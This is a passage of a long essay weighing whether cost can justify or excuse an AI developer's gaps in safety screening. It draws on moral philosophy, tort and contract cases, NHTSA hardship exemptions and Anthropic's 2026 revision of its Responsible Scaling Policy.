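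White (2017), in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality*, doubts that a heavy burden is a good objection to a moral duty. Threatening an innocent stranger might be a person's best way out of a miserable life, yet nobody thinks the duty not to do so is too demanding. White also asks why we should count the burden on the person who has the duty and ignore the burden on those who go without help. In the screening example, excusing the developer from a $20 million expense would leave other people facing $50 million of expected harm.

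The philosopher Brian McElwee replies that people find it especially hard to impose burdens on themselves, and that morality should allow for this. White answers that what people can bring themselves to do depends partly on their institutions, which may deserve criticism. That seems particularly true inside a company. If managers can't bring themselves to delay a launch because they would lose their bonuses, the company can change how it awards them.

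### Whether a company can claim such a permission

Scheffler based his permission on the fact that each of us has a personal point of view, from which our own projects matter more to us than they do to the world. Other philosophers appeal to the idea that our bodies and time belong to us, or that people matter in themselves and not only as means of producing good. These arguments don't fit a company very well. A company has projects, such as building a better model, but they matter because of the people who own it, work for it or use what it makes, so a developer that claims the permission is claiming it for those people.

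If 100,000 shareholders with equal stakes bear the whole $20 million, each loses $200. According to the Encyclopedia, the permission may grow stronger as the personal loss grows. For example, someone might be permitted to refuse a headache only if the benefit to others was less than five times as great, but to refuse the loss of their legs even if the benefit was twenty times as great. On that approach, a large cost spread thinly over many people gives each of them only a weak claim.

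In addition, managers make the decision, not the shareholders. Scheffler's permission lets people save their own lives instead of two strangers' lives, but a bystander who can save either one person or two must save the two. Managers could answer that their special duties to investors make them more than bystanders. They do have those duties, but it would be strange if a company could reduce what it owes the public by making more promises to its investors.

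Staff may have a better claim, since losing a job can upset a whole life. The strongest claim belongs to someone like a founder who has put ten years and all her savings into a small start-up. If a safeguard would bankrupt the firm, she would lose something very like what Scheffler wanted to protect. But she still has to explain why strangers should bear the danger her project creates.

If full screening would block vaccine researchers or close a hospital service, the customers' losses count at their ordinary weight as harm to other people, with no special permission needed. On this view, a large developer that cites cost as an excuse should therefore say who would lose what. If it can show only that its owners would lose $20 million, that does not justify the $50 million of harm.

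### The hiker and the ship

Joel Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977) describes a hiker caught in the mountains by an unexpected blizzard. She finds a locked cabin, breaks a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. She is surely justified, yet almost everyone would agree that she owes the owner compensation.

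Feinberg thinks this shows that the owner's right was still in force during the storm. If the right had lapsed, the hiker might choose to give him something out of sympathy, but she would not owe him anything. Feinberg borrows a distinction from the philosopher Judith Thomson. The hiker infringed the owner's right, since she acted against it, but did not violate it, because she did nothing wrong.

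Someone who holds the first view would say instead that property rights, stated in full, never covered emergencies. Feinberg replies that most of us don't understand them that way. He adds that any important right would be hard to state in full. A complete statement of the right to life would fill a book, and people who believe in that right would disagree about its contents. A safety duty that listed in advance every burden that could limit it would likely have the same problems.

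The Supreme Court of Minnesota reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910). In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm arrived. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, while the waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage.

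The court agreed that leaving would have been highly imprudent and that the crew had shown good seamanship. It still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. The majority compared the owner to a starving man who may take food without guilt but must pay for it when he can. Two judges dissented, arguing that the damage was an unavoidable accident and that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships to use it accepts that risk. Their argument would not help an AI developer much against a stranger who had no contract with the developer and never agreed to any risk.

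Compensation is not conclusive evidence that the duty survived. A defender of the first view could say that the shipowner's duty was only ever to avoid damaging the dock without paying for it, and that he fulfilled it by paying. This explains the $500 but fits less well with Ross's account of justified promise-breaking. He thought that we rightly feel some "compunction", though not shame, and that we have a duty to make it up to the other person somehow. Both make more sense if we have left a duty unfulfilled.

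People who cause justified harm sometimes owe nothing afterwards. Feinberg sees no duty to compensate the family of an attacker killed in self-defence. He contrasts this with a case in which an attacker has tied a child to the front of his tank. A defender who can survive only by blowing up the tank may do so, but then owes the child's parents something. People who might die if a request goes unscreened resemble the child, because they have done nothing to lose their claim to protection.

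*Vincent* would be less useful as a legal precedent. The court said the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock by accident. A developer's position lies between that accident and what the shipowner actually did. The developer deliberately leaves some requests unscreened, but it does not know that harm will follow, and harm follows only if a criminal acts. If leaving those requests unscreened was reasonable, an ordinary negligence claim would fail too. The developer may therefore have a moral duty to pay but no legal duty.

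### What the developer would still owe

Suppose the developer does need its compute for the hospital service, and the service does enough good to outweigh full screening for now. The developer can then justifiably leave part of its duty undone, but it still has the remainder, which is whatever it owes after doing so.

The hiker should tell the owner what she did, since otherwise he can't claim what she owes him. The developer should likewise disclose the gap in its screening. It shouldn't publish which requests go unscreened, because attackers would use that information, but it can give the details to a regulator and tell the public that the safeguard is incomplete. In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed something similar for companies that continue developing models despite unacceptable risks because their competitors are doing so. These companies would openly tell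 their employees, their board and the authorities that they were going ahead and that it was no longer safe. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls this proposal, which he helped METR develop before joining Anthropic. He would now tone down its language, because a company may spend a long time unable to show either that a risk is low or that it is high. A developer in that position can at least disclose its uncertainty.

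The developer also owes some protection in the meantime. The storm justified burning some furniture but not the whole cabin, and a shortage of compute likewise justifies only the smallest gap in screening that it makes necessary. The developer could run a keyword filter, which takes little compute, on the remaining 30% of requests, limit how many requests new customers can make, and keep records so that it can check suspicious accounts later.

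If the gap causes harm, the developer must make amends. For damage to property this can mean full payment, as it did in Duluth. No payment can make up for a death. A developer worth $2 billion also could not cover a $10 billion disaster, so it should arrange insurance or set money aside before relying on the exception. If the year passes without harm, it owes no compensation, just as the shipowner would have owed nothing if the dock had not been damaged.

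Finally, the developer has to complete the screening once the obstacle is gone, just as the hiker can't stay in the cabin until spring. On the first view, the duty begins only when costs fall, so a developer could wait for that to happen. On the second view, the duty was there all along, so the developer has a reason to end the shortage by ordering more chips, making its classifiers more efficient or moving the hospital service to another supplier. The crew of the Reynolds similarly called for a tug instead of just waiting for better weather.

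### Risk reduction per unit of business pain

Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends a different kind of weighing. He argues that safety policies should aim for roughly as much risk reduction as possible "per unit of business pain". He led the rewrite of the company's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which in February 2026 dropped the implied promise to pause development unilaterally if the company could not keep risks low.

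He gives weight to business goals only because he thinks safety policies that ignore business costs end up producing less safety. The people who carry out an expensive measure are often the company's most safety-minded staff, and they may have to neglect more important work to do it. Employees who think a requirement is unreasonable tend to follow its wording but ignore its purpose. And if safety rules are very expensive and bring little benefit, people inside and outside the company may turn against safety work in general.

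Karnofsky draws some of his evidence from Anthropic's own experience. The old policy led the company to focus on preventing theft of its models, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He considers those limits a reasonable bet but worries they drew effort away from many smaller, duller security improvements. The policy also implied that more capable models would need protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no way to do that within two years without something close to a pause, which he opposed for a company acting alone. Staff could attempt long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

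He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the dangerous abilities that would trigger the requirement. He doesn't think the company reached any unreasonable conclusions as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a very strict duty can make a company's risk assessments less honest, which harms safety apart from any financial cost.

The old policy had successes too. Karnofsky believes that without it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to attempts to bypass their safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. That goal proved ambitious but achievable, and he thinks good commitments should be both. He compares this to running, where aiming for a personal record leads to a faster time than aiming for a world record.

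In this argument, business costs matter only because of their effect on safety, so it doesn't depend on whether a company can have a personal permission. If a safeguard would exhaust the security team or drive customers to a more reckless competitor, Karnofsky can count that against it (whether competitors' conduct changes what a developer owes is a separate dispute). But he has given no reason to count a loss of profits that wouldn't affect later safety work.

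A developer also can't use a ratio of safety to cost to decide how much it must do in total, only what to do first. Suppose the riskiest 10% of requests cost $2 million to screen and screening them prevents $20 million of expected harm, while the other 90% cost $18 million and screening them prevents $30 million. The developer gets the most safety per dollar by screening only the first group, but screening the rest would still prevent $12 million more in expected harm than it costs.

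Most of Karnofsky's argument is about which commitments a company should make, and a company that has already made one is in a different position. Anthropic's policy always said that the company could revise it. But Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. For Ross, people make an implicit promise when they intentionally lead others to count on them, even if they never say "I promise". If Anthropic did that, it owed something to the people who relied on it, even if it was right to change the policy. An open explanation would be part of what it owed, and the regular public risk reports introduced by the new policy might be another part.

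### Judging one's own case

Under the second view, someone has to decide whether the cost outweighs the duty, and that is usually the company that would bear the cost. A commenter on Karnofsky's post says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks it never showed when Anthropic would really pause, because that depended mostly on whether its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea, and they could change the policy if they didn't. He compares this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then shares them all by using a clause that lets it change its privacy policy.

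Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee whose earlier remarks the commenter had quoted, replied that he had only been explaining the policy at the time, which had clear conditions for when the company would pause. This may be a fair account of his remarks, but it does not answer the objection, because a duty gives other people little protection if the company can remove it whenever it finds the cost too high.

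Karnofsky denies that revising the policy was easy. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, a year before it appeared, and he wants people to judge such changes on their merits. He also expects more honest risk reports now that an alarming conclusion no longer commits the company to a pause. That is plausible, but staff may now have a reason to conclude that a safeguard is not worth the burden, much as they once had a reason to conclude that a model was not dangerous.

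A legal duty can avoid part of this problem, because legislators or regulators may already have weighed the cost when they wrote the rule. A company that weighs it again may be counting the same reason twice, as the philosopher Joseph Raz warned. For moral duties and public commitments, the remainder offers some protection. A shipowner who knows he must pay for damage to the dock has good reason to consider whether tying up there is worth it. But this protection works only for harms that the company can afford to repair.

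For larger harms, someone outside the company has to check its reasoning in advance. Karnofsky supports external review, partly because reviewers do not share the company's "problematic incentives". But the new policy requires it only once models reach a very high level of capability. He explains that Anthropic had little experience of such reviews and would have little recourse if a reviewer with access to its secrets criticised it unfairly in public. In the meantime, the company planned to seek reviews voluntarily, and a review of its current risk report was already under way.

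## Third view: the breach is wrong, but cost can lessen blame or penalty

A developer can admit that it had a duty to screen every request and that nothing outweighed this duty, but still ask for leniency because complying was so hard. This is an excuse, and it may lessen the developer's blame and perhaps its penalty.

People often show one another this kind of leniency, but the law gives companies very little of it when expense is their only excuse. It offers some companies relief from costly safety rules, but usually before they break them.

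### When a burden becomes an excuse

In *A Plea for Excuses*, the philosopher J. L. Austin (1961) described an excuse as a way of denying responsibility for a bad act. He thought few excuses clear a person completely, and that worse harms call for better excuses. For example, a person can plead that he wasn't looking if he treads on a snail, but not if he treads on a baby. By that standard, a developer needs a much better excuse for a gap in its bioweapons screening than for a late report.

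Many excuses work by showing that a person meant no harm. A developer could offer such an excuse if a software fault had switched off its filter unnoticed. But the hypothetical developer knows that it leaves 30% of requests unscreened. Kelly argues that even people who knowingly do wrong, and could have done better, sometimes deserve less blame. Her examples include a prisoner who brutalises another inmate to avoid looking weak, and a soldier who shoots a civilian on a superior's orders. She would ask how reasonable it is to expect someone to act morally despite such obstacles, which must be severe enough to unsettle almost anyone.

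*Excuse, justification and collapse*, a paper on criminal law, develops this idea into two standards. An act is wrong if the reasons against it would outweigh the reasons for it in the judgment of an ordinary reasonable person, who has normal self-control, treats everyone's interests alike and will make a considerable sacrifice to do the right thing. But people are culpable only when they fall below what we can fairly and humanely expect of them, which may be less. In one example, a mobster threatens to beat Janice's son unless she steals costly equipment from the hospital where she works. The theft would do more harm than the beating, so it is wrong. Yet few parents could weigh their own child's safety as a stranger would, and we may not want them to. Janice therefore deserves less blame, or none. English law would give her a defence of duress only if a sober person of reasonable firmness,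 with characteristics such as her age and health, would have done the same.

On this account, cost can be an excuse when it creates a burden that nobody could fairly expect a reasonable person to bear. That doesn't depend only on the amount of money involved. McElwee (2022), in *Cost and psychological difficulty*, separates the loss of welfare that a moral rule imposes from the psychological difficulty of following it. He uses the distinction to explain what morality permits, but it is useful for excuses too. Full screening would cost the hypothetical developer a tenth of what it spends on inference, yet its managers might find the expense easy to approve. A founder might agonise over a much smaller sum if she had to choose between paying for a filter and paying her staff.

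### Partial excuses

An excuse can reduce blame without removing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reasons against leaving requests unscreened have a weight of 100 and the reasons in favour have a weight of 60. Leaving them unscreened is then wrong by a margin of 40, whatever pressure the managers are under. If that pressure means we can fairly expect them to give the reasons against a weight of only 80, the margin for judging their blame falls to 20, and they are about half as culpable. If we could expect no more than 60, they would be fully excused.

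Nobody can measure these weights precisely, but criminal courts make rough judgements of the same kind. In England, an abnormality of mental functioning that substantially impairs a killer's self-control can reduce murder to manslaughter. Kelly points out that courts typically consider a defendant's circumstances at sentencing, after they have established guilt. A developer's burden could similarly lower its penalty without casting doubt on whether it breached the duty.

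Pleading cost can also lead to a larger fine. Since 2016, judges in England and Wales have sentenced companies for safety offences under a guideline that treats "cost-cutting at the expense of safety" as an aggravating factor. A developer that left out a safeguard to save money would do better to show that it reported the gap itself and closed it quickly, since both count in a company's favour.

A company may also escape a penalty without an excuse. Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that diplomatic immunity is a defence but does not exculpate anyone. Similarly, a regulator that doesn't sue a developer because it has too few lawyers has not found that the developer deserves less blame.

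### Why an excuse may turn into a justification

It is hard to explain why leaving out a safeguard is still wrong if the burden of including it is too heavy for anyone to have to bear. If the omission is not wrong, then the burden justifies it rather than excusing it, or the duty never extended that far. *Excuse, justification and collapse* concedes that this problem probably can't be solved in morality without a fuller theory of which acts are wrong. For criminal law, it proposes separating two tasks. A legislature deciding what to forbid has to weigh reasons as a public institution, while a court deciding how much to blame one frightened person can allow for that person's fears and attachments.

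This solution gives a company little help. Janice has an excuse because she loves her son more than she loves strangers, and we sympathise with her. We have no similar reason to sympathise with a company that wants to protect its revenue. If lawmakers have already considered the company's costs in deciding how much it must do, it is hard to see why the same costs should also lessen its blame or penalty.

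The difference between an excuse and a justification also affects what other people may do. A common view among lawyers is that outsiders may help someone whose act is justified, but may not help someone who is only excused, and may even use force to stop that person. If the developer has only an excuse for its gap in screening, the cloud company that hosts its model should not help keep the gap open, and a regulator may step in to close it.

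### Whether a market can put a company under duress

A developer that says it had to launch early or lose its investors would not normally have a defence of duress in criminal law, because that defence normally involves a threat of violence. A competitor that launches first is only exercising its right to compete. Contract law does recognise economic duress, but the pressure must be illegitimate, and hard bargaining doesn't qualify. Even illegitimate pressure only lets the victim escape an agreement with the party that applied it, and doesn't permit the victim to endanger strangers.

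A lot of market pressure is also closer to temptation than to a threat. *Excuse, justification and collapse* mentions Plato's ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. Most people might give in to temptation if nobody could ever catch them, but that would not excuse them. A developer that could earn an extra $100 million by launching in June is in a similar position.

Bankruptcy is more like a threat, but a company cannot feel fear, and its shareholders normally lose only what they invested if it fails. People inside the company may have their own excuses. An engineer whose manager will fire her unless she switches off a filter has a fair claim to leniency, particularly if her visa depends on the job. The manager has a weaker claim, and a company that rewards him for doing this has almost none. The case for excusing a whole company is probably strongest for a tiny start-up, where the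 owners, managers and staff are the same few people.

### Excuses for violating a safety statute

American courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as negligence in itself. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of the law, limits this rule to cases where the statute is meant to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. It also recognises five excuses:

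- The violation was reasonable in light of the person's childhood, physical disability or physical incapacitation.
- The person used reasonable care in attempting to comply.
- The person neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the statute apply.
- The authorities presented the statute's requirements to the public in a confusing way.
- Compliance would have created a greater risk of physical harm than the violation did.

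Expense is not on the list. An earlier version from 1965 included people who were "unable after reasonable diligence or care to comply", and people facing an emergency they had not caused through their own misconduct. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Restatement 6.04* gives an example of such an emergency, a burst tyre that the driver reasonably thought was in good condition. The 1965 list was not meant to be complete, so a developer could ask a court to add expense to it.

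It would probably need a better argument than the truck driver's in *Impson v. Structural Metals*, a Texas case in which the court relied on the 1965 list. The driver had overtaken a car too close to a junction, and said he had forgotten the junction was there and that the warning sign was small. The court held that neither was a legally acceptable excuse.

A developer whose well-maintained filter suddenly crashed could rely on either list. A developer that tried hard to screen every request but could not get enough chips in time could perhaps do so too. One that had the chips, or could easily have bought them, was able to comply. If it planned from the start to screen only 70% of requests, it could not excuse itself under the 2010 version by arguing that reasonable care always allows for cost, as it does under the Hand formula. That version requires care "in attempting to comply", and the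 developer was not attempting to comply.

Lawyers use "excuse" more broadly here than philosophers do. Someone with one of these excuses was not negligent, so the victim cannot claim damages for negligence. A person who violated a statute because obeying it would have been more dangerous did the right thing, so philosophers would call the violation justified.

### Rising costs in contract law

Contract law is also strict about cost. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every American state has adopted for sales of goods, sellers can escape a contract if an unforeseen event makes delivery impracticable. But according to the official comments, which the D.C. Code reprints, "Increased cost alone does not excuse performance" unless the increase comes from something unforeseen that changes the essential nature of the task. A severe shortage caused by a war, an embargo or the unexpected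 closure of major suppliers may qualify, but a rise in market prices is not enough, because companies sign fixed-price contracts to protect themselves against that risk.

A dairy's costs rose by 23% between June and December 1973, and it asked to be released from a contract to supply milk to schools in Elmira, New York. In *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City Sch. Dist* (1974), the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, refused because economic hardship alone was not an excuse. The court contrasted this with an older case in which builders had agreed to take gravel from someone's land, but the remaining gravel was under water and would have cost at least ten times the usual amount to extract. The judges in that case thought the cost difference was so great that there might as well have been no gravel.

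The hypothetical developer's case is much closer to the dairy's. Screening the remaining requests would cost it $6 million a year, or 3% of what it spends on inference, and it could have predicted this expense when it designed the product.

A seller excused from full delivery must still deliver what it can. The Maine Legislature's *Excuse by failure of presupposed conditions* requires a seller that has lost only part of its capacity to divide what remains among its customers. According to the D.C. Code comments, when prices have risen, the seller must take particular care not to neglect customers with contracts in favour of new buyers who will pay more. By analogy, a developer that lost a fifth of its chips could not stop screening altogether while running its most profitable product at full capacity.

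These rules do not apply directly to a public safety commitment, which is not a sale. One reason to be gentler with a developer is that nobody pays it to make a public commitment, whereas the schools were paying for their milk. On the other hand, people whom a bioweapon might kill cannot buy protection elsewhere, as the schools could have bought milk from another dairy.

### Hardship exemptions for small carmakers

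American law lets some companies plead economic hardship against a safety rule if they do so in advance. In 1972, Congress gave small carmakers a way to seek more time to meet federal safety standards. Under the U.S. Code's *General exemptions*, a company can apply if it made no more than 10,000 vehicles in its most recent year of production. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can grant an exemption only if compliance would cause "substantial economic hardship", the company has tried in good faith to comply, and the exemption is in the public interest.

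The company must submit a complete financial statement and describe its efforts to comply. The public can comment on the application, and NHTSA must publish its reasons if it grants an exemption. The exemption lasts up to three years, after which the company can apply again. Each exempt car carries a permanent label identifying the standard it does not have to meet.

In January 2008, NHTSA temporarily exempted Tesla from new rules designed partly to make air bags less dangerous to children and small adults. The Federal Register's *Tesla Motors, Inc.; Grant of Application for a Temporary Exemption* (2008) explains that the start-up had based its first car, the Roadster, on Lotus's Elise sports car and expected to use Lotus's air bags, which were supposed to meet the rules. Tesla learned that Lotus would miss the deadline only after committing itself to the Elise design. Tesla had lost more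 than $43 million from 2003 to 2006 and could not develop its own air bags. NHTSA thought a refusal would probably put the company out of business in the United States.

Tesla still had to fit standard air bags and certify that the car passed a crash test with a belted dummy. A rival, Miles Automotive, objected that it was developing an electric car that would meet every standard. NHTSA replied that the effect on safety would be negligible, because Tesla would sell few Roadsters and their owners would seldom drive them. NHTSA renewed the exemption in 2011.

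That same year, NHTSA refused to exempt Pagani, an Italian maker of about 25 luxury sports cars a year. According to the Federal Register's *Pagani Automobili SpA; Denial of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2011), the new air bags would cost Pagani €4 million to develop, about twice its total profit from 2004 to 2010. But from 2011 to 2014 it expected to make €5.4 million even if it sold no cars in the United States, compared with €8.6 million if it got the exemption. NHTSA accepted that this was a hardship, but not a "substantial" one.

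NHTSA had also become less patient. Small carmakers had been subject to the air bag rules since 2006, and by 2011 they could get the technology from suppliers. The agency now thought every company entering the American market should expect to bear the expense. Pagani argued that children would rarely ride in its car, but it had proposed no way to keep them out.

Some later exemptions were very narrow. NHTSA's *Group Lotus plc; Grant of Petition for a Temporary Exemption* exempted one model from a single crash test for the front passenger seat. The Department of Transportation's *Notice of grant of petition for temporary exemption* allowed the carmaker Czinger to use windscreens that did not meet the scratch-resistance standard.

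An exempt carmaker breaks no rule, so it needs no excuse. But the scheme shows what lawmakers expect from a company that says safety is too expensive. The company has to apply before it falls short, prove that it tried to comply, and let someone else decide. Any relief is temporary and public. If OpenAI's leaders refused their safety team's requests for chips as Kahn's sources described, they met none of these conditions. Anthropic did better when it rewrote its framework in 2026, since it published the change and its reasons, but it still decided for itself whether the change was justified.

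A similar scheme for AI would have to work faster. NHTSA published Tesla's application in July 2007 and took another six months to decide, and an AI developer might replace a model in that time.

### Predicaments of a company's own making

People who cause their own predicament usually lose some or all of the excuse. Kelly notes that we feel less sympathy for someone whose troubles began when she gambled away her pay. Kelly would ask whether the person should have avoided the situation and could have done so without too great a burden. The second condition matters because every chip shortage results from some earlier decision, even if only the decision to start an AI company, and if any such decision could defeat an excuse, no developer would ever have one.

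NHTSA considered a company's earlier conduct when it refused to let Morgan, a small British carmaker, sell its traditional roadster without any air bags for three years. *Morgan Motor Company Limited; Denial of Application for a Temporary Exemption* (2007) describes how Morgan's supplier stopped making the car's air bags in 1997. Morgan fitted the last of them to a run of 80 cars, which sold out immediately, and then decided to keep selling the model. Morgan had lost more than $3.6 million over five years, and NHTSA had recently exempted another of its models from the newer air bag rules. But Morgan had known since 1997 that it could get no more of the old air bags, and it offered no evidence that it had approached another supplier. Ferrari, which won an exemption in 2006, had listed the suppliers it approached, the alternatives it rejected and the cost of each part it would have to change.

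Suppose a developer's chip supplier fails to deliver a week before a release. Under the D.C. Code comments, a seller in this position would be excused only if it had taken "all due measures" to secure its supply. The comments cite a 1932 New York case about a dealer who agreed to sell about 1.5 million gallons of molasses from a particular refinery. The dealer never signed a contract with the refinery, which then cut its production, and the dealer had to pay damages. A developer with a firm contract and a sensible reserve of chips has a much better excuse than one that relied on a salesman's assurances.

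Even the careful developer has an excuse for only a short time. In the first few days, its managers may struggle to work out which services they can cut without hurting customers who depend on them. After a month they have had time to decide, and they can't blame the supplier if they are still accepting more requests than they can screen. The developer also shouldn't profit from the shortage. Under the same comments, a seller who uses a supplier's failure as an excuse must give the buyer its rights against that supplier, up to the amount of the buyer's contract. Similarly, a developer that wins damages from its chip supplier could spend them on screening or on compensating victims.

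Suppose a developer had enough chips in March but assigned them to a new video product, and by June it cannot screen every request. Although the shortage is real and the safety team may be doing everything it can, the developer has no excuse because it had a fair opportunity to avoid the shortage in March. The safety team has an excuse if it had no say in that decision.

The answer is less clear if the developer kept enough chips in March for the demand it reasonably expected, and demand then doubled. It may have an excuse for the first few days, until it can limit new customers. But if its own staff had warned in March that demand could double, it probably has no excuse even for those days.

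### Whether companies may treat fines as prices

Regulators also have to consider how a lenient penalty will affect what companies do next. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied the effect of a small fine at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The other four centres had no fine. The monthly fee was about 1,400 shekels.

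At the six centres with the fine, the number of late parents rose over several weeks and settled at about twice its original level. There was no such increase at the other four. When the six centres abolished the fine after 12 weeks, parents kept coming late just as often.

Parents may have stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the teachers and started seeing it as a service they could buy. Or they may have feared a worse penalty, such as losing their child's place, until they learned that it was only 10 shekels. AI developers could learn a similar lesson from a regulator that accepted the first plea of cost and imposed a token fine. But the experiment involved only ten centres and a very small fine, so it is not evidence that large fines fail, and companies with legal departments may not respond as parents do.

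Some lawyers think companies are entitled to treat fines as prices. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1982 that managers not only may but should break regulatory rules when it is profitable. In their view, the size of a penalty shows how much society wants companies to spend on compliance, so a company that can pay the penalty and still make a profit has no reason to comply. They made an exception for laws against violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves. It is unclear whether that exception covers a duty to stop a product from helping mass murderers, since the duty is a regulatory rule whose purpose is to prevent violence.

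Robert Cooter distinguished prices from sanctions in a 1984 article. A price is what people pay to do something permitted, while a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, treat legal penalties as sanctions. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders accused Massey's directors of letting the company put profit ahead of safety law. The judge wrote that Delaware "does not charter law breakers". In his view, directors who knowingly cause a company to break the law for profit are disloyal to the company.

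Even if companies may treat fines as prices, the fines would have to match the harm. Suppose the hypothetical developer's unscreened requests carry a proportionate share of the risk. Screening them would cost $6 million a year and prevent $15 million of expected harm. If the developer faced a single fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, it would save money by not screening them. The fine would have to be $15 million to match the harm, or $45 million if the regulator caught only one offender in three.

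A regulator that does not want its fines to work as prices can order the company to comply as well as pay, and can fine a second breach much more heavily. It can still reduce the first fine for a developer that had a real emergency and reported it promptly. After NHTSA's refusal, Pagani had to fit the new air bags or stay out of the American market, and could not pay a fee to sell its cars lawfully without them.

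## Fourth view: a developer that cannot afford full safety should hold back

On the fourth view, a developer may not assume that it will offer its model and argue only about how much safety it can afford, as developers that plead cost usually do. The developer chose to build the model, and if it cannot pay for the safeguards the model needs, it can build a less dangerous one, wait until it has the money, or accept fewer users. Because it can always meet its duty in one of these ways, the price of the safeguards never excuses leaving some of them out.

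### The option of not building

A haulage firm that cannot afford working brakes must leave its lorries in the yard. Its duty is to have working brakes on any lorry it sends out, so even a bankrupt firm can comply by sending none. The firm loses only the money it would have made by endangering other people on the road.

The moral argument about AI has the same form. Full screening costs the hypothetical developer $20 million a year only because it chose to offer a model that can help people make biological weapons. Unlike the passer-by at the pond or Allan Goldman, the developer created its own predicament and hopes to profit from it. The people a weapon might kill had no say in that choice, receive none of the profit and cannot opt out. They bear the extra risk when the developer saves $6 million by leaving 30% of requests unscreened.

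Some lawyers want liability rules to reflect this argument. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), the law professor Keith Porcaro proposes strict liability for advanced AI, which would make a company pay for the harm its AI causes, however careful the company was. American courts already apply this rule to dynamite blasting, because some danger remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro thinks the same is true of AI models that can break into computer systems, and that strict liability would stop AI companies from passing their costs on to the public. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the rule for activities that risk physical harm, so it might not cover stolen data.

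Under strict liability, the developer could go ahead but would have to pay for any harm afterwards. That is not enough when the possible harm exceeds what the developer could pay. Under the fourth view, such a developer would have to hold back before anyone is hurt.

### A cricket ground that cannot be made safe

Judges in negligence cases usually ask what precautions the defendant's activity needed, and rarely ask whether the defendant should have been carrying it on at all. Lord Reid went further in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a House of Lords case about cricket.

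In August 1947, a batsman at the Cheetham Cricket Club hit a ball out of the ground and it struck Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house. The ball had travelled almost 100 yards and cleared a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. Stone sued the club for not taking enough care to keep balls in. Lord Porter, one of the judges, counted only six balls that had reached the road in 38 years.

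Lord Reid asked whether the risk was so small that a reasonable person, thinking about safety, would have done nothing about it. He thought that person should consider how likely a ball was to hit someone and how serious the injury might be, but not how difficult prevention would be. If cricket could not be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, he said, "it should not be played there at all". The test came up again in the High Court of Justice in *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), an appeal about a woman hit in the eye by a cricket ball while walking through a London park.

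Stone lost because the Lords thought the risk was tiny. But Lord Reid called the case "not far from the borderline" and said he would have decided it differently if the risk had been anything other than extremely small. The hypothetical developer creates a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion disaster, a risk that is hard to call extremely small. On Lord Reid's approach, a court that considered the risk substantial would not ask whether the developer could afford $20 million for screening.

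Lord Reid did let cost matter when the risk was small. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, a 1966 case about an oil spill in Sydney Harbour, he said that a reasonable person would ignore a small risk only for a valid reason, which could include considerable expense. Cost could therefore excuse a developer from dealing with remote dangers but not substantial ones.

Later English judges have generally been less strict, and have weighed the burden of precautions against larger risks too. They have also hesitated to close cricket grounds. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), balls from a village ground kept landing in the gardens of new houses next door. A majority of the Court of Appeal held the club liable, but a majority also refused to order it to stop playing, so the club could carry on and pay for the damage. Paying afterwards is tolerable when the harm is broken windows and roof tiles, which money can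 replace, but much less tolerable when the harm is a pandemic.

### Cotton dust and the meaning of "feasible"

A legislature can forbid regulators from balancing cost against safety. Congress did this for some workplace dangers in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires the Secretary of Labor to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". The main case on that phrase is the US Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981).

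Cotton dust can cause byssinosis, or "brown lung", in mill workers. The disease begins with a tight chest on Monday mornings and can end in permanent disability. By one estimate, at least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, or one in 12, had its most disabling form. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set strict limits on the dust, which it expected to cost the industry $656.5 million. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *High court bucks Reagan policy in cotton-dust ruling*, the industry put the cost at $2.5 billion and said this expense would price American textiles out of the world market.

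The textile companies argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the costs of its limits and their benefits. The Court disagreed by five votes to three. Justice Brennan wrote that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that Congress had placed workers' health above all considerations except those that would make protecting it unachievable. He gave an example in which a cost-benefit analysis favoured a limit of 1,000 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air, but a limit of 500 was feasible. Requiring OSHA to follow the analysis would force it to choose the weaker limit, and the word "feasible" in the statute would have no effect.

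Even so, OSHA could act only against significant risks, and the Court suggested that the agency might not be able to require five respirators where one would protect workers equally well. Mills had up to four years to comply fully, but they had to supply respirators in the meantime.

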